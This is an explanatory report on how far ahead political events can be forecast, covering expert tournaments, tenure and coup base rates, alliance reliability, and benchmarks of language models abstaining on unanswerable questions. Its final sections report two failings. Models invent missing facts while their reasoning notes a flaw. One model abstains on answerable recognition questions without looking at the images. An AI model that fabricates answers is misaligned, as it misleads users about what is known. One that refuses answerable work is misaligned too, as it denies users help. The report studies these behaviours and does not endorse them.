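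Tetlock and colleagues suggest that Skeptics and Meliorists bet in advance on the size of the experts' advantage, measured in standard deviations. For forecasts beyond five years, Skeptics might expect an advantage of zero, give or take 0.1, and Meliorists 0.2, give or take 0.15. The study found an advantage of 0.4 for proliferation. If both bets are normal distributions, that result is about 800 times as likely under the Meliorists' bet as under the Skeptics'. On borders, experts did worse by 0.08, which is about six times as likely under the Skeptics' bet. These ratios only illustrate how such a bet would work, because nobody placed the bets beforehand and the calculation ignores sampling error and the inclusion of five-year forecasts in the results.

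Part of the dispute is about which events matter. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answer Nassim Taleb and co-authors, who accuse tournament advocates of claiming to measure extreme risks. They deny that this was ever the aim, and see no need to choose between better probability estimates and more awareness of systemic risk. The two schools' argument is slightly off the point for deciding what a model should flag, because their bets concern whether experts beat generalists, and a flag depends on whether anyone beats the base rate.

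### Larger samples at shorter distances

The Good Judgment Project, a later Tetlock tournament, mostly covered questions one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart of forecasters' AUC by how far ahead they forecast, taken from an unpublished report to the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Just before a question closed, nearly all forecasters favored the correct outcome. About 375 days before, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance, but "superforecasters", the tournament's top performers, still did substantially better. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

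Some people could forecast these questions a year ahead, but a regular forecaster might reasonably have concluded that nobody could, and wrongly flagged them as unforecastable. A model that estimates the limits of forecasting from its own record could make the same mistake.

Public forecasting websites offer far more data. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus, two sites used mainly by hobbyists. The longest forecast covered about ten years on PredictionBook and nearly four on Metaculus, but half of the forecasts on each site covered about four months or less.

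Across all forecasts, distance was almost unrelated to accuracy. Its correlation with Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus, where more distant forecasts were very slightly worse, and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where they were very slightly better. When niplav compared whole questions, the longer-running ones again had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, but there was no reliable pattern on Metaculus. A 2021 analysis by Dillon, which niplav cites, also found that more distant forecasts were more accurate.

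Only comparisons between forecasts of the same question gave the expected result. On both sites, people who forecast nearer to the question's resolution did better on average.

niplav also tried to calculate a horizon, defined as the distance at which a fitted curve reaches a Brier score of 0.24. (Anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.) With one type of curve the horizon was 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. With another it was 75 days for Metaculus and less than a day for PredictionBook. niplav warns against believing these numbers too much, and their spread is a good reason not to.

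The 50% benchmark is also a problem because a forecaster who knows only the base rate of a rare event can easily beat it. Tetlock and colleagues use this benchmark when they extend their curves into the future. They project that border forecasts will be no better than 50–50 guesses just after 50 years, and that proliferation forecasts will still be better than guesses after 100. But border forecasts had already lost most of their advantage over the base rate by 25 years.

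### Why distant questions can look easier

Questions about the near future tend to concern elections, markets and votes, while questions about distant dates tend to concern slow changes, such as population or climate, which people often understand better. An average over all questions at each time horizon therefore mixes the effect of time with the effect of subject.

An invented example shows how the mix of questions can reverse the trend. Suppose forecasters score 0.20 on election questions a month ahead and 0.22 a year ahead, while on border questions they score 0.04 a month ahead and 0.06 a year ahead. Both kinds are harder to forecast a year ahead. But if elections make up 80% of the month-ahead questions and only 20% of the year-ahead ones, the average score improves from 0.168 to 0.092. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and niplav thinks it probably explains the PredictionBook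 result.

Comparing forecasts within a question removes the difference in subject, but some of the improvement near a deadline reflects only the shorter time left for something to happen. The question "Will this minister leave by 31 December?" covers twelve months in January but only one in December, if the minister is still in office. With a steady 3% monthly risk of departure, the best expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.029 over the year, even if nobody learns anything about the minister's prospects. To separate this effect from that of better information, researchers would need to compare each forecast with the base rate for the time remaining.

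The choice of questions also affects how far ahead events appear to be forecastable. Tetlock and colleagues looked for a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, in which questions are neither hopeless nor trivial. A test made of questions nobody could answer, such as who will be US president in 25 years, would favour the Skeptics, while one made of easy questions, such as whether Iceland was likely to build a nuclear bomb, asked in 1997, would favour the Meliorists. The researchers therefore chose variables that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and left out countries that nobody would suspect of building a bomb.

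These choices are sensible for comparing forecasters, but they make the results a poor guide to political questions in general. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* acknowledges that people who aim for the zone must themselves forecast which questions will be hard. It adds that if every proliferation question had been as close a call as Iran, the value of expertise would have fallen almost to zero. A set of questions in the zone also leaves out many of the hopeless ones, which are the ones a model should learn to flag.

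No one can draw a random sample of all political questions, because nobody knows how to list them. Tetlock and colleagues propose that Skeptics and Meliorists take turns nominating questions that are hard for the other side, which would at least balance the biases in the choice of questions.

### No single cut-off

A model could not do well with a fixed rule such as "flag anything more than five years away". The rule would flag long-range questions about nuclear proliferation, on which experts still had about half the possible skill at 25 years. It would also let through many questions about leader turnover, on which experts had trouble beating the base rate even well under five years ahead. Moving the cut-off would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

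The causes of an outcome would be a better guide for a model. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the three commentators on the 25-year study, proposes "causal regularity" as the main influence on how far ahead people can forecast. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a nuclear bomb, and forecasters can check for both, while borders change in many ways that depend on local circumstances. Treisman also argues that expertise helps most with moderately regular processes, since everyone can predict very regular ones and nobody can predict very irregular ones.

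Regularity can even make the distant future easier to forecast than the near future. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* recounts Treisman's finding that the effect of economic development on democratization was easier to forecast over long periods than over short ones. In such cases, a model that always became less confident with distance would be more confident about the harder forecasts.

Some distant events are also easier to forecast conditionally. Poast cites John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to large-scale war. The prediction depended on NATO dissolving, but NATO expanded instead. A model asked about Europe in 25 years might be unable to improve on the base rate for war but still provide useful information about how the risk depends on NATO.

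Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, give another reason to consider distance and subject together. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Kalshi and Polymarket prices as probabilities varies with the subject, the time left and the size of trades. Political prices are often too close to 50%. A model should therefore not treat a price of 55% on a political contract as sufficient evidence that nobody knows the answer, because the traders' information may justify a more confident forecast.

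## How predictable are wartime alignments and officials' tenures?

Forecasters can partly answer when John Healey, Rachel Reeves's successor as Chancellor, will leave the post and whether Japan would fight in a war over Taiwan, although nobody can name the exact day or be certain what Japan would do. A model that flags either question as wholly unforecastable leaves out the parts that forecasters can answer.

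Tetlock and colleagues report that experts in the Expert Political Judgment project had trouble beating base rates on leader turnover. This is discouraging about expertise, but a user can still learn a good deal from the base rate.

### Forecasting a tenure from its median

The simplest model of tenure assumes that the risk of leaving never changes. Statisticians call the rate of departure among people still in post the hazard. *Converging Work-Talk Patterns in Online Task-Oriented Communities* (2014), which models how long developers stay in online projects, gives the general rule that the share of people remaining after time t is the exponential of minus the hazard accumulated so far. If the hazard is a constant r, the rule becomes

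S(t) = exp(−rt).

Suppose half the people who take a post leave within 24 months. Setting S(24) to 0.5 gives r = ln 2 / 24, or 0.0289 a month. The chance of leaving is 1 − exp(−0.0289), about 2.8%, in any one month and 29% within a year. Ten percent of people leave within 3.6 months and 90% within 79.7 months, so an 80% interval for the departure runs from about 4 to 80 months. If Healey's post followed this pattern, a forecaster in December 2026 would give an interval from April 2027 to August 2033.

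This is almost useless for predicting the date a minister will leave, because even the most likely month, the next one, has only a 3% chance of being right. The probabilities can still guide decisions. A charity that would gain £20,000 from a project if the minister is still in office in a year, and nothing otherwise, can afford to spend up to about £14,000 on it.

Tetlock and colleagues give the chance of at least one event in T periods as 1 − (1 − f)^T, where f is the chance of an event in one period. This assumes that the periods are independent and the risk stays the same. They also describe two incorrect shortcuts. Adding the monthly risks would give this minister a 102% chance of leaving within three years, instead of the correct 65%. Averaging them would give 2.8% however long the period.

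A constant hazard also implies that someone six years into the job is as likely to leave in the next year as someone who just started. Real hazards often change with time in office. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) found that emperors' risk of violent death was high when they took the throne, perhaps because new emperors lacked political skill. It fits a power law with several change points to their reigns. Under a pure power law, the median time remaining grows in proportion to the time already survived, so an emperor in his tenth year would be likely to last longer from then on than one in his first.

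Elections concentrate much of a leader's risk of leaving office in a single month. Suppose a leader has a 1.5% chance of leaving in an ordinary month and a 40% chance in the month of an election ten months away. The chance of leaving within a year is 49%, compared with 17% if there were no election. A forecaster who predicts that the leader will leave in the election month has a 35% chance of being right.

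### What predictors add

Researchers try to improve on a single rate by adding facts about the case. One common method, the Cox model, multiplies the hazard by a factor for each fact. If a scandal tripled the minister's hazard, for example, the monthly risk would rise from 2.8% to 8.3%. The best way to test whether real predictors help this much is to use cases the modellers did not use for fitting.

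In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) ran such a test for leaders who lose power outside their country's rules, mostly through coups, mass protests and armed revolts. Their monthly data on up to 168 countries included 45 of these changes between March 2001 and March 2014. They built seven models around different explanations, such as protest, financial trouble and contagion from neighbouring countries, and combined them into one forecast. The models estimate separately whether a country is at risk and, if so, when its leader will fall.

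On the test months, the combined forecast had an AUC (a measure of how well forecasts separate events from non-events) of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for giving every country the same base rate. The test included only 8 months with a change and 3,764 without, and the AUC's standard error is about 0.09 by a standard approximation. The combined forecast classified 99.2% of the test months correctly, but always answering "no change" would have been correct for 99.8%. Beger and colleagues caution that accuracy is misleading for such rare events.

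A forecast for April to September 2014, delivered on 8 May, put Thailand among the countries at highest risk of irregular change, but gave it only a 9% chance. Thailand had a coup two weeks later. A reader of Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) asked whether the forecast meant a 91% chance of no irregular change. Beger replied that it did, but that 9% was 50 times the base rate. He was comparing a six-month forecast with a monthly base rate of 0.17%. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so the forecast was about nine times as high.

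A ninefold increase is very informative, even though the event remains unlikely. A model would have been wrong to flag the Thai question as unforecastable, and also wrong to predict a coup confidently. Single cases are also poor evidence about forecasts like these. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), the team's later post-mortem on Yemen, gives even the top-ranked countries six-month probabilities of only about 4% to 6%. At those probabilities, most of the forecast changes will not happen, and some changes will happen in lower-ranked countries.

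Beger and colleagues found that leaders tended to fall sooner when inflation was high, currency reserves were low or people were protesting against the government. Poverty and repression distinguished the countries at risk. The level of autocracy and the nearness of an election had no clear effect in the models that included them, though both might seem obvious predictors. Elections presumably matter more for leaders who leave by the rules, whose exits this study did not try to forecast. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, does find that regime type affects both how often people attempt coups and how often they succeed, with military regimes especially vulnerable.

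The models seem better at identifying which leaders are at risk than at predicting when they will fall. The contagion model received about two-thirds of the weight in the combined forecast. Its clearest predictors, repression and acts of resistance within the country, belong to the part that identifies countries at risk, and its predictors of timing were weaker. A forecast based on each country's own historical rate might therefore have achieved much of the same AUC. This would fit with Tetlock's finding that experts struggled to improve on base rates, since the statistical models may have succeeded largely by giving each country a better base rate.

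### Sorting countries into two camps

A forecaster of wartime alignments has fewer cases to learn from, and the cases are not independent, because countries choose sides partly in response to one another. Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett tried to model this in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). Their method has three steps:

1. Give each country a size and each pair of countries an affinity, which is positive if the two tend to get along and negative if they tend to clash. For Europe before the Second World War, Axelrod and Bennett derived affinities from ethnic conflict, religion, border disputes, type of government and recent wars.
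2. Calculate an energy for every way of dividing the countries into two camps. For each pair in opposite camps, multiply the two sizes by the affinity, then add up the results. Energy is low when friends are together and enemies apart.
3. Look for minima. Start from any division and let one country at a time change camps if this lowers the energy. A division that no single change can improve is a local minimum, like a valley in a landscape, and the theory predicts that countries will settle in one.

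In an invented example, countries A, B and C have sizes 5, 4 and 1. A and B are rivals, with an affinity of −1. C gets along with both, but has a higher affinity with A (1) than with B (0.5).

| Camps | Pairs kept apart | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A and C against B | A–B, B–C | −20 + 2 = −18 |
| A against B and C | A–B, A–C | −20 + 5 = −15 |
| All in one camp | none | 0 |
| A and B against C | A–C, B–C | 5 + 2 = 7 |

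The theory predicts that C will side with A. But if the affinity between B and C were 1.5, the first energy would rise to −14 and C would side with B. No plausible adjustment would put A and B on the same side. So the method may be much more reliable about the main rivals than about a small country with ties to both, though the small country's choice is the one people are likely to find hard to guess.

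Axelrod and Bennett applied the method to 17 European countries with data from 1936. There are 65,536 ways to divide 17 countries between two camps, including putting them all in one camp. They found only two local minima, and the lower one matched the wartime alignment except that it put Poland and Portugal in the German camp. A random division would match at least 15 of the 17 about once in 425 tries, or about once in 210 if the modeller could choose the better of two random divisions. Axelrod and Bennett call the result a successful prediction in their *Response to Galam's Comment*.

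Random divisions are a weak baseline, however. A better comparison would be with the predictions of a well-informed diplomat in 1936, who already knew that France feared Germany. Axelrod and Bennett also knew how the war had turned out when they chose the affinities, the weights and the measure of size, so hindsight could have influenced which choices seemed reasonable, even if they didn't deliberately tune any of them.

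Later work on Portugal shows how easy it is to fix a wrong prediction once the outcome is known. In *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, Hatamian changed the method to allow countries to be neutral and to account for the distance between them. Either change alone moves Portugal out of the Axis camp. Both are sensible, but since each gives the known answer, we can't use the war to tell which is right, and they might give different predictions for the next one.

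The physicist Serge Galam also challenged the mathematics, arguing in *Comment on ‘A Landscape Theory of Aggregation’* (2001) that the model does not include most of its claimed results. *Optimizing conflicts in the formation of strategic alliances* (2000) finds that minimizing conflict does not always produce two camps, and that earlier studies were inconsistent with their own principles. A model with only two camps cannot predict that a country will stay out of a distant war, which may be the country's most likely choice.

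Even a sound version would sort countries into camps without giving the probability that each placement is correct. To estimate that probability, researchers would need to apply the same method, unchanged, to many wars and count how often countries joined the camps predicted by the lowest-energy arrangement.

### How often allies honour their commitments

Written alliances provide more cases. Researchers find wars that triggered a country's treaty obligations and count how often the country met them. The published estimates range from 14% to 75%, so they don't provide a single base rate for alignment questions.

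Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares several estimates of alliance reliability. The oldest are by Sabrosky and by Siverson and King. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's is one of the few that cover the decades after 1945. The earlier *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, by Leeds, Long and Mitchell, found alliances much more reliable. The newest estimate is in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025).

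| Study | Period | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all types of alliance | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1945–2003 | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | about 200 years | about two-thirds |

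(Storm also gives Sabrosky's figure as 20% in a footnote.)

Much of the difference comes from what researchers count as a broken promise. The early studies asked whether countries joined their allies in war. Leeds and colleagues point out that many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many don't require fighting at all. For example, the United States had limited its obligations under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to defend Pakistan against India in 1971. Once Leeds and colleagues counted only what each treaty required, the estimate roughly tripled. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) also estimates about 75%, and treats the remaining quarter as decisions that researchers should be able to explain.

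In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, states honoured defence pacts less often after 1945 than before. Storm counts 59 tests of these pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards. The published percentages correspond to 42 honoured commitments out of 102 overall and 6 out of 43 (14%) after 1945, which leaves 36 out of 59 (61%) for the earlier period. If the 43 later cases were independent, the margin of error on the 14% would run from about 6% to 28%, but they are not, since a single war can test several commitments at once. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly for alliances with many members, but they attribute the lower figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

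Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also count a country as helping an ally only if it suffers at least 100 battle deaths or contributes at least 1,000 troops. Arms, bases, political support and shows of force that end a crisis early do not count. By this standard, the United States has honoured none of its alliance commitments since 1945. Storm narrows the US record to five real tests. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so fighting for one would have meant fighting the other. Another is the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, where the treaty's vague wording makes it unclear whether the United States had promised to fight at all.

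Finally, researchers can only study alliances that have been tested. Only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a qualifying war, compared with 53% in the earlier period. NATO is not among the tested alliances because the only attack that led it to invoke its mutual-defence clause, on 11 September 2001, came from a non-state group. Storm argues that attackers probably avoid the firmest alliances, so the tested ones are weaker than average. Selection can also distort comparisons between countries. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions where their commitments go untested.

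Storm concludes that alliances may be more reliable than the estimates suggest. Whether a forecaster should correct for this depends on the question. Suppose half of all alliances are firm and would hold 90% of the time, and the other half are weak and would hold 40% of the time. The average is 65%, but if attackers choose weak alliances three times as often, only 52.5% of the tested ones will hold. The 65% figure is the right estimate of how reliable alliances are in general, but a forecaster predicting what an ally would do if an attack came should start from 52.5%, because an attack suggests that the attacker saw the alliance as weak.

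The studies therefore give a forecaster several base rates, and the wording of a question can narrow the choice. The higher estimates fit "Will the ally do what the treaty requires?", while the lower ones fit "Will it send at least 1,000 troops?" A model should establish which of these the user means before concluding that no defensible base rate exists.

### From forecastable to unforecastable

The table lists versions of each question from most to least forecastable. The order is a judgement, and the two questions in the same row are not necessarily equally hard.

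| Officials' tenures | Wartime alignments |
|---|---|
| On what date will an official leave whose fixed term ends this month? | Will a country that already has troops in a war still be on the same side next month? |
| Which countries are likeliest to lose their leader irregularly in the next six months? | Will a country fight for an ally that has just come under attack, if the treaty clearly requires it? |
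| Will a minister with no known troubles leave within a year? | Would a treaty ally of the United States join a war over Taiwan if the Americans did? |
| In which month will that minister leave? | Which side would a country without a treaty take in a war between two powers that have never fought? |
| Who will hold the post in 25 years? | Which side would it take in such a war 25 years from now? |

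The questions in the two columns get harder for different reasons. A forecaster who cannot name the month of a minister's departure can still give a probability for every month, because many past ministers have left office. Towards the bottom of the alignment column, the base rate itself becomes doubtful. The number of comparable cases matters more here than the number of measurable variables. A model's answer should include how many cases its base rate comes from, and how many separate wars or governments those cases represent.

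A longer horizon usually makes questions harder, but it doesn't always make the forecaster less confident. In the 24-month example, the chance that the minister will have left is 2.8% after one month, 50% after two years and 99.9% after twenty. The answer to the yes/no question is therefore most uncertain at two years and almost certain at twenty, though the forecaster uses only the base rate throughout. Guessing who will hold the office gets steadily harder as the horizon lengthens.

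A useful forecast can look like a failure when a user asks for too much precision. If a user asks exactly when a minister will leave, a model can say that the date is unforecastable and still give the 29% chance of departure within a year and the interval of 4 to 80 months. For wartime alignments, it can likewise estimate the chance that a country gives any help separately from the chance that it sends troops.

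Hypothetical conditions cause a different problem, because nobody can score a forecast about a war that never happens. They can also combine several questions into one. A book reviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026) draws on interviews with more than 100 experts about how alliances would fare after a war over Taiwan. It considers four scenarios, which differ in whether the United States intervenes and whether China gains control of the island.

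A model can answer part of a question by forecasting each scenario separately. Suppose there were good grounds for thinking that an ally would fight with 80% probability if the United States intervened and 10% if it did not, but estimates of the chance of American intervention ranged from 20% to 80%. The overall chance that the ally fights would then be anywhere from 24% to 66%. The model should report the two conditional forecasts and apply the flag only to whether the United States would intervene, because giving only the midpoint would hide the disagreement and refusing to answer would withhold both forecasts.

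## Do language models recognize questions that nobody can answer?

Since 2023, researchers have run tests that come close to measuring whether language models recognize questions that nobody can answer. They give models a mix of questions with and without definite answers and count how often the models abstain, meaning that they decline to give a definite answer. Recent models often abstain when they should, but in most of the tests, a question about the future counts as unanswerable just because nobody knows the outcome yet.

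### The first datasets

Yin and colleagues published an early dataset, SelfAware, in 2023. It mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and they scored each reply by its similarity to standard expressions of uncertainty. SelfAware does not record why each question is unanswerable, so a score cannot show whether a model handles questions about the future better than, say, questions of opinion.

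*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ). Crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions without a definite answer and explained what made each one unknown. Three workers then voted on which of six categories each question belonged to.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Future unknown | 659 | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? |
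| Unsolved problem | 437 | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? |
| Controversial | 676 | How do you describe happiness? |
| False assumption | 520 | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? |
| Counterfactual | 568 | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? |
| Ambiguous | 577 | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? |

For the other half of KUQ, the researchers chose 3,447 answerable questions from three older question-answering datasets, selecting ones similar to the unknown questions. A reply counted as uncertain if it contained or closely resembled a phrase on a fixed list, such as "It is difficult to predict."

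GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.762 on this test. F1 combines the share of unknown questions on which a model expresses uncertainty with the share of its expressions of uncertainty that are about unknown questions; a perfect score is 1. Amayuelas and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four versions of Meta's Llama 2 on KUQ examples. The table also shows how often each version answered the known questions correctly.

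| Llama 2 version | F1 before | F1 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.561 | 0.685 | 25% | 21% |
| 13B | 0.512 | 0.735 | 15% | 24% |
| 7B chat | 0.742 | 0.742 | 30% | 21% |
| 13B chat | 0.545 | 0.788 | 33% | 22% |

Fine-tuning raised the larger chat model above GPT-4 but did not improve the smaller one's F1. On SelfAware, which was not used in training, three of the four models improved. The two chat models answered about a third fewer questions correctly after fine-tuning, though Amayuelas and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight. They suspect that the models had started expressing uncertainty about questions they could have answered.

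### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection of such tests, *AbstentionBench*. It combines 20 datasets, including most of KUQ, and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. They tested 20 models and sorted the questions into six categories. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The table gives an example of each category and the recall of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

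| Category | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stale information | What is a television series' current audience score? | 95% |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss a college basketball tournament? | 82% |
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | 73% |
| Missing context | How many bolts does it take? (The question does not specify for what.) | 69% |
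| False premise | When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |

The two most relevant categories are stale questions, whose answers changed after the model's training, and questions with unknown answers. Stale questions are knowledge gaps like the one about Rachel Reeves. Questions with unknown answers are the closest to unforecastable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that leading models struggled with every category except this one. Recall was almost perfect on one set of unknowns, from the BIG-Bench benchmark, but close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details.

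The unknown-answer category contains questions about the future, but also unsolved scientific problems and requests that a text-only model cannot carry out, such as translating an audio file. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles questions about the future.

The scores also depend on the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which Kirichenko and colleagues used to decide whether each reply was an abstention. Its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time, and it identified 83% of the replies that people considered abstentions. Its prompt included a label showing whether the question called for abstention, which could push borderline verdicts towards the expected result, although the prompt warned that the label might be wrong.

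Larger models were hardly better. Averaged over the datasets, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a recall of 68%, compared with 66% for the 8-billion version. The mid-sized Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest recall, at 71%.

### More reasoning, less abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were worse at recognizing questions that have no answer, although the extra steps might be expected to help. Recall on these questions fell from 66% to 46% in one pair and from 71% to 43% in the other, an average drop of 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by three to five points.

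The reasoning model s1.1 answered the question about bolts by settling on the Golden Gate Bridge and giving the number 1,000,000. Letting the model reason at greater length made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but its recall stayed level or fell. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers in training biases models towards giving definite answers.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's o1 fit it only partly. On science questions with missing context, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. But *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a later test on robot instructions, also found that abstention fell with more reasoning effort across the GPT 5.4 family.

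A short instruction can make a model abstain more often when a question is unanswerable. In Li and Gu (2026), *AbstentionOPSD*, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. When Li and Gu added two sentences telling it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if not, the figure rose to 75%, and its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the model's default behavior rather than an inability to recognize unanswerable questions.

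### Scores of 2026 models

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, compared their own abstention-trained model with three commercial ones on parts of AbstentionBench. These are the commercial models' recall scores:

| Questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answers (BIG-Bench) | 96% | 100% | 83% |
| Controversial (KUQ) | 93% | 86% | 100% |
| Maths with missing information | 68% | 62% | 62% |
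| False premises | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Stale information | 36% | 73% | 20% |

Recognizing questions with unknown answers again looks nearly solved, but the percentages are consistent with only about 23 such questions, so a single reply changes a score by more than four percentage points.

The low scores for stale information may not be failures. AbstentionBench labels a question stale if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after the models it first tested were trained. A newer model may have learned the new answer, and then it should give it. If Pan and colleagues kept the original labels, they would have marked such a model down for answering correctly. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects more generally that benchmarks of this kind classify the question, although the reason a model cannot answer varies by model.

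More recent models abstain readily, sometimes when they should answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests whether models can work out from satellite images how land has changed. It includes 12 questions with insufficient evidence, which each model attempts three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 36. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 39% of its attempts at recognition questions, where abstaining counted as wrong. In these cases it typically stopped after two tool calls, and 95% of the time it had not looked at an image. GPT-6 Sol did much better overall, abstaining correctly in 35 of 36 attempts and wrongly in only 5% of its attempts at recognition questions.

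*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then tested them again with the correct option replaced by a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%, depending on the model. Replacing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, so abstention depended far more on the model than on whether a correct option was present. Some first-round abstentions may have been appropriate because the model couldn't answer the question, but a model that recognized when no option was right should have abstained much more often in the second round.

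A high recall is therefore weak evidence of recognition unless the same model also answers the questions that can be answered.

### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 argue that models often detect that a problem is unsolvable but answer it anyway. The simplest evidence is in the models' written reasoning. Li and Gu found that when Qwen3-4B wrote that a premise was missing, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

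Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on maths problems altered to be unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but the models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. Otherwise they made up the missing information or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

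To test whether the model had recognized that a problem was unanswerable, the researchers interrupted its failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could then abstain correctly. They also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often explained correctly. But that request reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a correct explanation shows that the model can find the flaw when told to look, not that it had already noticed it.

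Second, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes could tell the two kinds apart with more than 80% accuracy. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a problem is solvable, but not that the model uses it. The activations came from the reasoning process, so a probe might also be detecting expressions of doubt in the text the model had already generated.

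Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, avoided that problem by measuring ten small models before they generated any text. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers subtracted the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention from the highest among tokens that could begin an answer. The sign of this margin correctly predicted 98% of the time whether the model would answer or abstain.

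On KUQ and two other datasets, the margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUC of 0.81. But it still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. The researchers traced this to a small set of components inside each model. Those that promote answering act in the earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was 12 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding whether to answer.

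That improvement is good evidence that models contain usable information that doesn't reach their replies. But the margin's AUC of 0.81 means it still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order, so the model may not have detected the problem for some of the questions it answered wrongly.

Recognizing faulty maths problems is also very different from recognizing unforecastable questions. A careful reader can find a missing number from the text alone, but whether anyone can forecast a minister's resignation depends on the evidence available in the world. A model could therefore be excellent at spotting missing premises and still be unable to tell which political questions are forecastable.

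### When a probability counts as a failure

Few of these tests use events that are hard to predict. An exception is *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), which asked 12 leading models whether a share's price would be higher ten trading days later. The cases were close to coin flips, with half of the prices rising. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could predict the outcome.

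The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when asked the question alone, and 54% of the time when the prompt included a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, panels of invented numbers had about the same effect as real ones, so the increase did not come from information in the numbers. But when Aggarwal told the models to judge first whether the question could be answered, they called it irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and they almost never gave a forecast after calling it that.

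Aggarwal counts *any* probability as a failure, including 50%, the ideal forecast for a coin flip, so this looks more like another case of recognition without abstention than it is. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the failure rate with the full panel drops from 54% to 7.5%. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 that always answering 50% would have scored. But the models' main fault was modestly poor forecasting, not confidently claiming to know the unknowable.

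Aggarwal acknowledges a clearer problem with a similar test about rain ten days ahead. The panel in that test included a probability of rain from weather models, which have some skill that far ahead. A language model that read 24% on the panel and answered 24% may have given the best available forecast, but the test still marked it wrong.

Other benchmarks differ in how they score hedged replies. Kirichenko and colleagues told their judge that an approximate answer with a disclaimer could count as abstention when the facts might have changed. The judge in *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test about the physics of videos, is instead told to count a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to one. The reply recommended earlier for a minister's resignation, "About 3%, and more research is unlikely to change the figure much", contains both a forecast and a flag. Either kind of judge has to classify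 it as an answer or an abstention, and neither checks whether 3% is a good estimate.

### Words that give the answer away

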